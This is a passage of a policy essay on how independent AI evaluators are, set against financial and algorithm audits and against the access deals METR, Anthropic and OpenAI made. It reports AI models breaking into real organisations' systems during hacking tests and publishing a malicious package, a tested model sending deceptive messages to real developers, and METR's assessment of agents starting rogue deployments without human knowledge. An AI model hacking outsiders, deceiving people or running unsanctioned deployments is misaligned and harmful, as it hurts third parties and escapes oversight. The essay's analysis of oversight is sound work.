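| Secrecy | Accounts public, auditors' working papers private | Ratings public, some of the borrower's data private | Contracts and operations often secret | Training and safeguards largely secret; developers may redact reports |
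| Movement of staff | Common; American law imposes a waiting period for some posts | Common; American agencies must review the work of analysts who leave for a client | Not established | Common; no general waiting period |
| State as customer | Minor | Governments borrow, so they need ratings | Major | Governments use AI models and fund some evaluators |

Financial auditors, like many AI evaluators, are paid by the companies they assess, but they are supervised much more closely. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a US rule that requires registered audit firms to disclose in writing, before accepting a client and every year afterwards, any relationship that might reasonably seem to affect their independence. AI evaluators have no equivalent duty. Comparing AI evaluation to financial audit today may therefore be too generous, since it looks more like accounting before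 governments began to regulate it.

### A few large buyers

Irregular's clients include Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. If the four paid equally, losing one would cost Irregular a quarter of its income from them. A large accounting firm rarely depends so heavily on one client.

But there are also few sellers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) named only six private evaluators: Apollo Research, Faculty, Gray Swan AI, Haize Labs, METR and VirtueAI. Others have entered since, but a developer that wants a respected evaluator still has a limited choice. This gives the best-known evaluators some bargaining power and, for now, limits opinion shopping.

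In the nine audit systems they studied, Stein and colleagues found that governments tended to take a larger part in auditing where an industry had few companies, risks were uncertain, information was sensitive, checks were expensive and failures could hurt outsiders. In aviation, public bodies help to design the checks, gather the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors gather and judge the evidence, and public bodies supervise the auditors. Frontier AI has more in common with aviation than with radio devices on these measures, so Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the tests most critical to safety. Their study describes how governments divide the work but does not measure which division works best.

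### Measurement without settled rules

A financial auditor who disagrees with a client can often point to an accounting rule. An AI evaluator usually can't, because nobody has agreed how much dangerous help from a model is too much, or which tests would reliably reveal it. Credit rating is a closer match, since agencies use their own methods and must make predictions. Rating agencies seem to have favoured valuable customers most in complicated deals, which outsiders found hardest to check.

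AI evaluators also offer less certainty than financial auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the lowest. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the paper considers the top two levels infeasible for now. It also warns that a correct finding may become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems. A company's accounts for a past year do not change in this way. If a model later proves dangerous, its evaluator may have the excuse of having tested an earlier, safer version, but an auditor who approved false accounts has no similar excuse.

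### Access by invitation

Listed companies in the United States must publish audited accounts, so one that shuts out its auditor will soon be in trouble with regulators and investors. An AI developer that refuses an evaluator often loses only the evaluation. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual outside audits from 2028, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Brundage and colleagues find that, for now, developers usually grant access to confidential information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees.

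*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control over a test's design from control over the resources needed to run it, including computing power, funding and access to the model. It applies this distinction to twelve African projects and to three joint exercises by an international network of government AI safety institutes. Evaluators who controlled the design but not the resources were at most partly independent. In the joint exercises, the institutes in charge also ran the models. Kenya's institute contributed tasks and translations, but there is no record that it ran a model itself.

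The result is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to continue testing without a provider's approval as part of independence. Their distinction still helps compare the markets. A financial auditor mainly needs a client's records and staff, but an AI evaluator also needs expensive computing and continued use of the product, and the developer may supply both.

### Who answers for an evaluator's mistake?

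Investors who read an audit report may lose money if it is wrong, which gives them a reason to want strict auditors. AI can harm people who never bought the product or saw a report about it. Scholl argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that this weakens the demand for strict checks. People who buy a building want it to meet the fire code, but some AI customers may prefer a developer with a lenient auditor, because they get extra features while others bear much of the risk.

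Evaluators themselves can also harm outsiders. In 2026, models from Irregular's four big clients broke into the systems of real organisations during its hacking tests. Irregular had left some test environments connected to the internet by mistake, and in one test the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models gained access to the systems of three organisations. One model also published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 outside systems. The victims had no contract with Irregular or the developers and had not agreed to take part.

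Anthropic and Irregular both had a chance to prevent this. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but neither company had properly checked. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but that does not settle who should pay for damage. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours for an evaluation involving thousands of simulations, so a court might ask who set the deadlines.

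Contracts between the companies may divide the costs among them but do not necessarily limit what a victim can claim. A Lawfare article explains that under American law, a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people it has no contract with. The article is about developers, but the same principle could apply to an evaluator that runs hacking tests. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) quotes the law professor Ryan Calo, who thinks courts are unlikely to hold AI makers liable without proof of negligence. Victims would probably have to show what each company should have done differently.

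That may be difficult, because the companies hold most of the evidence. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the records of such incidents are spread among parties with different interests in how others interpret them. The public also learned of the break-ins slowly. Irregular told the developers in late July, but Google did not confirm its incidents until September, seven weeks after Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Irregular says it timed its account to follow its customers' statements, "out of respect for their respective processes". An evaluator that waits for its clients lets them decide when victims and the public find out.

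Britain's AISI also had an accident in 2026, when a model it was testing sent deceptive messages to real software developers. AISI named the models involved, gave the number of incidents and promised an independent review. Irregular didn't say how many incidents there were, and The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* quotes the computer scientist Alan Woodward as saying that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". Public bodies can make dangerous mistakes too, but AISI had no paying customers to consider when it described what happened.

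The most prominent legal action so far is against a developer. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in and at least 80 other incidents during testing, according to *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI failed to supervise its tests properly. If courts place responsibility mainly on developers, evaluators will have less to lose from careless work, although developers will have more reason to check on them.

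Irregular's case concerns damage done during a test. It would be harder to hold an evaluator responsible for a mistaken report, such as one that found a model safe before someone used it to hurt people. The victims would have to show that the report affected the model's release and that a competent evaluator would have reached a different conclusion. Even financial auditors have limited duties to outsiders who rely on their work. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to make an accounting firm pay for mere negligence towards a lender that was not its client.

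### Conditions that favour independence

AI evaluation has some advantages over the older markets. Donors pay for much of METR's work, whereas financial auditors and the big rating agencies get most of their income from fees paid by the companies they assess. Adan and colleagues class a grant as under the evaluator's control, because the developer cannot withdraw it, but class free use of a developer's models as only partly so.

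Many evaluators also entered the field because they worry about AI. They may care more about catching dangers than about pleasing a developer, and their colleagues may think less of them if they are lenient. Like worried donors, they may be too ready to find danger.

Public institutes can repeat some of a private evaluator's tests, as engineering colleges repeated those of Gujarat's pollution auditors. An evaluator that expects AISI to examine the same model has a reason to be careful. These checks work only if the institute has comparable access and publishes enough for others to notice a disagreement.

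Outsiders can check an AI evaluation more easily than an audit of a company's bank records, because thousands of researchers and customers can test a model after its release. If users soon get a model to do something that an evaluator reported it could not do, the mistake becomes public. But outsiders can check much less about systems that a developer uses only internally, or about how a model behaves without its safeguards. Researchers who probe a closed model may also lose access to it or face legal threats.

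### Predictions for AI

If AI evaluation works like the older markets, its record should show the following:

1. Evaluators that developers pay will report fewer or milder problems than unpaid evaluators and public institutes that test the same model for the same danger. Similar findings from both groups would count against this.
2. Developers will invite mild evaluators back more often than critical ones. The prediction fails if evaluators regularly keep their contracts and access after damaging reports.
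3. Evaluators that take no fees will still be gentler with developers that give them early access than with developers whose models anyone can download. To test this fairly, researchers would have to allow for real differences in safety between the models.
4. Leniency will be greatest where outsiders cannot repeat the work, as with internal systems and confidential evidence. If reports on freely available models prove just as lenient, secrecy is not the main problem.
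5. As evaluations become routine, governments will increasingly accept them in place of binding limits, and public debate will shift from whether companies should build or release a system to how well they tested it. New laws that set firm limits, or continued public campaigning by groups that take part in evaluations, would be evidence against this.

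## What did the first paid audits of algorithms show?

The first paid audits of algorithms examined simpler systems than today's frontier models. In 2020, two companies that sell software for screening job applicants each paid an outside team to check its software for bias. New York City later required employers that use such tools to have them audited for bias, and the European Union required annual audits of the largest online platforms. In each case, the company under examination, or one that wants to use its product, hires the auditor.

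Critics have found many of these audits weak, for reasons that call for different remedies. Auditors may go easy on a client because it pays them. They may report frankly but examine too little. It may also be that no one acts on their findings or penalises companies that avoid audits altogether.

### HireVue and its press release

HireVue, a Utah company, sells software for video interviews and other assessments, which more than 700 employers were using by early 2021. In the audited product, applicants for junior jobs recorded answers on a webcam and played psychological games. Algorithms then scored them on eight qualities, such as adaptability and problem solving. The highest scorers went on to an in-person interview, the lowest were rejected, and a human reviewer looked at the rest.

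The auditor was O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, who wrote a well-known book criticizing algorithms. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) calls the process "an extended conversation". ORCAA read HireVue's documents and asked people how the product could fail them, including HireVue's data scientists and lawyers, one of its clients, and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical applicants. ORCAA and HireVue then chose the most serious concerns and listed steps to address them.

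The main concern was that scores might differ between groups. American regulators use a rough test for this called the four-fifths rule, under which each group's pass rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. If 75 per cent of men and 70 per cent of women pass, the women's rate is 93 per cent of the men's, which is acceptable. ORCAA concluded that HireVue's process ensured compliance with the legal standard for race, ethnicity, gender and age.

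The policy researcher Alex Engler writes in Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* that ORCAA, in its audit of HireVue, did not independently analyse the company's data or test its models. ORCAA also took HireVue's word on data security and on which improvements it had already made. The audit left out the custom assessments that HireVue builds to predict outcomes such as an applicant's future sales. Engler thinks the audit missed the types of model most likely to be biased.

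The process did uncover one problem. HireVue's software set aside about 5 per cent of videos for a human to score because they contained too little to analyse, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. Very short answers, such as "I don't know", were a major cause. HireVue began scoring these by algorithm, which closed the gap. However, equal rates of human review do not show that the algorithm scores short answers fairly, and ORCAA did not check the change.

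HireVue controlled publication of ORCAA's eight-page report. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* reported that people had to sign a legal agreement to read it. HireVue's press release, which anyone could read without signing one, quoted ORCAA as finding that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" (HireVue, 2021). ORCAA had written "The assessments", meaning the ones it had examined, so the bracketed word made the finding sound broader.

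The release mentioned that the audit covered an assessment for early-career applicants, but called this "a representative use case". ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. ORCAA had encouraged the company to pick a challenging case, which makes the favourable result somewhat more impressive, but the result is not evidence about products that nobody examined. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied mischaracterising the audit. Raji and colleagues use the episode to illustrate how a company can manipulate a consultant's work when it controls publication.

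ORCAA's fee may have influenced its report, but there is little evidence that it did. ORCAA was open about the limits of its work, including those that HireVue's press release obscured. But it also called the company's decision to commission an audit and act on it "evidence that HireVue cares about issues of fairness and bias". This was a generous judgement of a client's motives, and HireVue announced that the two would continue to work together. Still, the audit was weak more because of its narrow scope and the control over its publication than because of any visible bias in its findings.

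There was also no law requiring the audit and no agreed standard for what it had to include. Ryan Carrier, whose organisation ForHumanity runs a certification course for AI auditors, told HR Brew that such reports were "a consulting gig" (*What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean*, 2022). ORCAA's chief strategist, Jacob Appel, agreed that the lack of legal requirements was part of the problem. He wanted companies to be required to disclose audit reports as they do financial statements.

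Public criticism may have changed HireVue's software more than the audit did. In 2019, a HireVue executive said facial analysis could account for 10 to 30 per cent of an applicant's score. A privacy group complained about the company to the Federal Trade Commission, and the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian resigned from a HireVue advisory board. HireVue began phasing out facial analysis before ORCAA started its audit. Parker attributed the decision to negative news coverage and an internal finding that the benefit did not justify the concern.

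### The "cooperative audit" of Pymetrics

The start-up Pymetrics had job applicants play twelve games based on psychological research. Its software compared their play with that of an employer's best staff in the same job, typically 50 to 100 people, and recommended the applicants who played similarly. Before releasing a model, Pymetrics tested it on data from earlier players, usually more than 10,000, who had disclosed their gender and race. It claimed never to release a model that failed the four-fifths rule.

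Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, led a team that checked this claim in the summer of 2020. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues call their method a "cooperative audit", in which outsiders examine a willing company's system with access normally reserved for its staff. Pymetrics gave the team source code, internal documents and the working files from seven completed projects, including the full data for one of them. The auditors also watched an employee build and release a model to confirm that the files matched the company's actual practice.

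The contract and working methods included several safeguards:

- The auditors could publish unfavourable results after giving Pymetrics 30 days to fix any problems. The company could review their documents, but the auditors had the final say.
- Pymetrics paid the university through a grant, not the auditors directly, and paid in full before it received the findings.
- The auditors did not tell Pymetrics which tests they planned to run.
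- They published the contract, the budget and their other agreements with the company.

Contracts can also restrict an auditor for the company's benefit, as one of those agreements did. Wilson writes in *Algorithm Audits* that before he could see Pymetrics's code, he had to promise not to take a job with any of its competitors. This protected the company's trade secrets, but a rule to protect the audit's independence would have restricted jobs at Pymetrics itself.

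The results were mostly favourable. The code applied the four-fifths rule correctly to two genders and five racial or ethnic groups, and the models did not use demographic data as an input. The auditors also tried to produce a biased model that passed the tests by using false staff data, as a dishonest employer might, but they could not.

The auditors found that Pymetrics' software didn't prevent a data scientist from skipping the bias tests and releasing a model anyway. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors judged this a reasonable protection because two employees would have to collude to get around it.

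### Questions the auditors agreed not to ask

The auditors had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule, the way Pymetrics measured compliance with it, or its choice of groups. They also agreed not to test combinations of groups, such as Black women. Suppose equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women apply, and the model passes 60 per cent of white men and Black women but only 40 per cent of white women and Black men. The pass rate would be 50 per cent for men, women, white applicants and Black applicants alike. The model would comply perfectly with the rule for sex and for race, although the lowest pass rate among the combined groups would be only 0.67 times the highest.

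The team also did not examine whether the games measure anything that matters at work, which it considered beyond the competence of computer scientists. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, argue that audits of hiring tools often leave out this question and ignore the assumptions behind the tools' claims. A test that selects people by an irrelevant quality could pass a bias audit if it selected evenly across groups.

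*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) presents the audit as a key example of research with a conflict of interest. Pymetrics funded the work and supplied the criteria, and four of the audit paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. Young and her co-authors compare this with research paid for by tobacco and drug companies. Such studies can be rigorous but still favour the sponsor, because money goes to questions that do not threaten the sponsor's interests. Members of the FAccT community had already criticised Pymetrics in an open letter for marketing the study as a peer-reviewed "third-party audit".

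*Who Audits the Auditors?*, by Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, classes both this audit and ORCAA's as second-party audits, because it reserves "third party" for auditors who have no contract with the company. By that definition, most paid audits of AI developers would not be third-party audits either.

Wilson and his co-authors reply that the Pymetrics employees contributed background and discussion to the paper but did not write or alter the audit's methods or results. The fairness test came from American regulators, not the company. The auditors had considered working unpaid, but feared setting a precedent that would exclude academics and journalists without other funding. Graduate students also did part of the work, and an unpaid audit would have exploited them.

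The auditors' safeguards address the charge that Pymetrics bought the result, but not the charge that it influenced the questions they investigated. The auditors also had a reason to stay on good terms with the company. They hoped the project would encourage other companies to volunteer for audits, and a hostile first report might have discouraged those companies.

Engler nevertheless considers this audit much better than HireVue's. He notes that both teams were paid, but the more thorough one consisted of academics with other means of support. This fits the idea that dependence on clients does more harm than payment itself. But two cases are too few to establish this, particularly as the auditors had different skills and the companies allowed different access. Nobody without a contract examined the same models, so it is also unknown whether an unpaid team would have reported more problems.

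### New York City's Local Law 144

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, and must post a summary of the results online. The employer must also tell applicants in the city that it uses such a tool.

The auditor calculates the same kind of ratio as in the four-fifths rule, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law covers the combined groups that the Pymetrics audit left out. But it sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

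The city's rules bar people from auditing the tool if they helped to develop, distribute or use it, work for the employer or the tool's vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. An ordinary audit fee does not disqualify an auditor, so this is still a client-pays model. HireVue hired DCI Consulting Group, a human resources consultancy, to audit its algorithms under the proposed rules. In a press release issued as the audits began, before it had any results to report, HireVue (2023) claimed to lead the industry in fair and ethical hiring because it had engaged an external auditor.

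Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Some of the other employers may have used no automated tools, and some may have decided that the law did not apply to them, since it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. An outsider who finds no report therefore cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law, which the paper calls null compliance.

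An employer with a poor result also has a reason not to publish it. Published evidence of bias might help an applicant to sue, while the city can fine the employer at most $1,500 per violation, although violations can add up daily. The published audits may therefore be more favourable than the full set, even if every auditor was honest.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of the system. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective audit regime. Lobbying had narrowed the definition of an automated tool until most companies considered themselves exempt. The law also didn't make clear who counted as an independent auditor, and auditors struggled to get the data they needed from employers and vendors.

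The city department responsible for the law mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the department had received only two in two years. Applicants are poorly placed to complain because they may never learn that an algorithm played a part in their rejection. The Comptroller also reported that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

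Weak enforcement and a narrow definition explain most of this record. Payment may have biased some of the audits that took place, but it cannot explain why others never happened. A central fund for auditors' fees would not have helped much while employers could decide for themselves that they needed no audit.

### Annual audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, fundamental rights and public health. Article 37 requires an outside audit of their compliance at least once a year.

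The platform chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor must not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before the audit or the year after it. It can do DSA audits of the same platform for at most ten years in a row, compared with three years for a factory's auditor in Gujarat.

Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, expected these rules to favour the "Big Four" accounting firms: Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. They noticed that the final version of the supplementary rules added a sentence, missing from the draft, allowing a firm that audits a platform's financial accounts to also audit its DSA compliance. Such a firm could therefore risk losing a much larger financial audit contract if it gave a negative opinion on, for example, a recommendation algorithm.

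The accounting firms have long benefited from audit laws. According to Terzis and his co-authors, founders of firms that became Deloitte and PwC helped write an 1868 British railway law that required a form of accounting in which their firms specialised, and they became major railway auditors.

The Big Four won much, but not all, of the first round. EY audited Google and Meta, and KPMG audited TikTok. X, formerly Twitter, chose the consultancy FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia's operator chose Holistic AI, a start-up. The rules also allow the large firms to subcontract work to small specialists. Terzis and colleagues doubt that this would protect independence, because a subcontractor wants more work from the main auditor, and the main auditor decides how much of the subcontractor's criticism reaches the final report.

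### Platforms set their own benchmarks

The DSA's duties are broad, so auditors need benchmarks to judge compliance, and under the supplementary rules the platform proposes them. An auditor that wants better benchmarks can give a "positive with comments" conclusion, which still counts as a pass. Terzis and his co-authors fear opinion shopping, in which platforms choose auditors with undemanding standards.

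Article 37 also lets auditors leave out elements they could not audit, provided they explain why. This is sensible when data are missing, but Terzis and colleagues expect auditors to use it to skip questions that are hard to measure, such as a platform's effect on public debate. Accounting firms prefer standard, repeatable methods, but these questions need interviews, experiments and judgement. A report could then cover complaint forms in detail and omit the risks that led lawmakers to require audits.

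The platforms had raised a related objection to the supplementary rules, which require auditors to reach their conclusions with "reasonable assurance", a term from financial audit for a high but not absolute level of confidence. Google warned that auditors would interpret this standard inconsistently in such a new field. Booking.com argued that it suits subjects that auditors can easily quantify. Both companies had an interest in a lower standard, but the point about consistency is plausible. *Trust and Power in Platform Auditing*, from the Amsterdam research institute IViR, also discusses whether auditors' conclusions are consistent and what part business interests play in them.

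The overall opinions are a poor basis for comparing platforms. A negative conclusion about one duty makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform with one minor failure can receive the same overall opinion as one with many serious failures. Counting negative conclusions is not much better, because a platform with strict benchmarks may fail more of them than a platform with lax ones.

The first reports, published in late 2024, contained negative conclusions, including some from the large accounting firms. These auditors were evidently willing to criticise paying clients, at least on some points. Terzis and his co-authors made their predictions before any of these reports existed, based on the legal texts, companies' submissions and the firms' advertising. But the negative conclusions do not show whether the auditors were strict enough, because nobody has published an independent count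 of what they missed.

Enforcement is potentially much stronger than in New York. A platform must respond to its auditor's recommendations within a month and justify any that it rejects. The European Commission can also run its own investigations and impose fines of up to 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The audit contracts must accompany the final report, so outsiders can examine the auditor's terms. Platforms can, however, keep confidential material out of the public version.

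The DSA also lets outside researchers check some of the auditors' work. Under Article 40, approved researchers can request a platform's data to study systemic risks, and they do not need the platform to hire them. Like the backchecks in Gujarat, their work could expose a lenient audit, but only on the topics they choose to study.

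## Can developers influence evaluators they do not pay?

The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data, but evaluators of frontier AI rarely have a similar right, so they need the developer to share its models, open its records and let its staff talk to them. METR takes no fee for its assessments, but it may still hesitate to issue a harsh report for fear that the developer will not work with it again.

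METR might also eventually lose donations if it lost access, since some donors presumably support it because it sees things that other outsiders cannot. NPR describes the balance of power between evaluators and developers as lopsided.

A developer can exploit this dependence without punishing anyone. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since, according to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* notes that the companies had made no formal commitment to give METR access. There is no sign that they were retaliating for anything METR had found.

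### What METR gave up for access

In February and March 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small ones but could not make them highly robust. The companies shared their most capable internal models and much non-public information, but had no right to approve the public report. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval.

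METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) openly describes the concessions that came with this access. Until a company had approved the release of its non-public information, it could leave the project without anyone outside learning that it had taken part. Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR noted this only when it considered a redaction highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting details were omitted without readers being told. METR disputed few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.

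METR acknowledges that its need for strong working relationships with the companies influenced these decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. Leaving out claims that the writers cannot defend is good editing. It biases a report only if they are stricter with criticism than with praise, which readers of the finished text cannot check. The missing comparisons are a more definite loss, because a regulator or a large customer would want to know which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards. That is also probably the finding most likely to make a company withdraw.

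### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in put more pressure on the evaluators because OpenAI's agents had already caused harm. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI. According to Reuters, they spent six days there over three visits, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps in the data.

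OpenAI then redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments, though they said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They praised the access OpenAI had eventually given them. But they also said the risk of deterring developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

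This admission is the most direct evidence so far that a developer can influence an unpaid evaluator's report. The researchers said they were worried for the public rather than for their own careers or funding, because a harsh report would make companies investigate the next accident alone. A developer benefits from this fear without threatening anyone, and evaluators who care deeply about safety may feel it most strongly.

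The researchers also showed some resistance to influence. They noticed that records were missing, asked for them and stayed three times as long as planned. Their report made the scale of the incident public. However, they could only ask for records they had noticed were missing, and changes to emphasis and tone matter because many readers will never study the evidence.

### The evaluators' conditions

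Evaluators tried to settle the terms of such work soon after Amodei and Altman promised in September 2026 to embed them. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on 18 September, which more than 200 researchers eventually signed. They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and, in a personal capacity, people from METR, Transluce, SecureBio and Vals AI. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five main demands:

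- Evaluators should have full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Frontier developers should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings.
- Each developer should embed several organisations and let them report disagreements with one another and with its staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, and able to speak to the company's board without a filter. Redactions should be temporary and protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
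- Developers should not retaliate against unflattering findings, for instance through lawsuits, and evaluators should be confident of keeping their funding if they publish them.
- Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of the senior employees who do comparable work, including candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff.

The letter would allow a developer to pay an ordinary fee, but it would seem to exclude Accenture because it has a separate business promoting Anthropic's tools. The letter's exception for intellectual property could be very large, since much of the evidence about a model's dangers concerns how the developer built it.

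The protection against retaliation covers lawsuits and funding, but a developer can still respond to criticism by not inviting the evaluator again. Joe Bak-Coleman makes this objection to AEF-1, the voluntary standard that the letter recommends, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). He imagines an evaluator who fears that he will lose both a job offer from the developer and any further evaluations unless his report is glowing. He argues that AEF-1 checks for current employment but not pending job offers, and that it cannot stop the hope of future access from influencing a report.

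An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), describes how closely the forum's members are connected to the AI industry and to one another through donors, boards and former jobs, and treats such evaluations as captured. These ties are a good reason to doubt the evaluators' independence in appearance, but they do not show that any evaluator changed a finding. The point about future access is harder to answer, because a contract for one assessment cannot normally oblige a company to commission the next.

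### Who may publish?

Amodei had written in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that outsiders working in their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and forbidding evaluators embedded at one developer to work at another at the same time.

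Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that it normally redacted confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. According to one source, Anthropic had softened its position in talks with some evaluators by 8 October.

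Reuters also saw a contract under which an evaluation firm could not publish confidential information in its reports without the developer's consent. Such clauses are routine in technology companies' contracts, but in an evaluation they can matter as much as a veto over the report. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model may be hiding its reasoning, and the best evidence is how the company trained it. The developer can let the conclusion stand but remove the evidence as a trade secret. The published criticism then looks like an opinion, and readers have little reason to believe it over the company's denial.

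Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and signed the open letter, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so.

### Anthropic's three levels

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Reuters describes three levels of evaluator, which the company was still developing.

| Level | Access | May the evaluator publish without approval? | Evaluator |
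|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | No | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Yes, but Anthropic can redact; the evaluator can challenge redactions publicly | Not established |
| Third | Close to that of an employee | Yes, on similar terms to the second level | METR |

At the third level, Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can describe the kind of material removed and say whether it agrees with the redactions, but it cannot reveal the material itself. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues working on risks from misaligned AI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

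Anthropic says it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators are supposed to see this material and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic compares them to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently inside the largest banks. But a bank cannot remove those inspectors, because they work for a public authority with legal powers, whereas METR's team is at Anthropic by invitation.

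Evaluators at the first level are in a weaker position. Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after its current review. A trial period is reasonable, since a new evaluator may misunderstand what it sees or be careless with secrets. But SecureBio must write its review knowing that Anthropic will read it before deciding whether to grant these rights. SecureBio cannot be sure that Anthropic won't reward leniency, even if Anthropic has no intention of doing so.

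### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on the developer's employees being willing to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the case.

The dismissed researchers say the reasons they were given were pretexts. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says the company told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside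 safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denies. Wang warned that the dismissals signalled to remaining staff that they should not raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

OpenAI responded that the three fired researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It later spoke of a "significant breach of trust". Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. The researchers had urged OpenAI in a letter to keep working with outside evaluators and to allow open discussion between the evaluators and its staff. OpenAI said it agreed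 with these recommendations.

Neither side has published evidence that would let an outsider decide between them. OpenAI may have enforced a rule that any company with valuable secrets would need. It may also have used that rule against inconvenient employees. Some of the harm to evaluators could be the same in either case. Staff now know that contact with METR came up when colleagues lost their jobs, and if they cannot tell exactly what those colleagues did wrong, their safest course is to say little. The dismissed researchers reported this chilling effect on their former colleagues, though they are not neutral.

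Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors the following month.

### OpenAI's contracts

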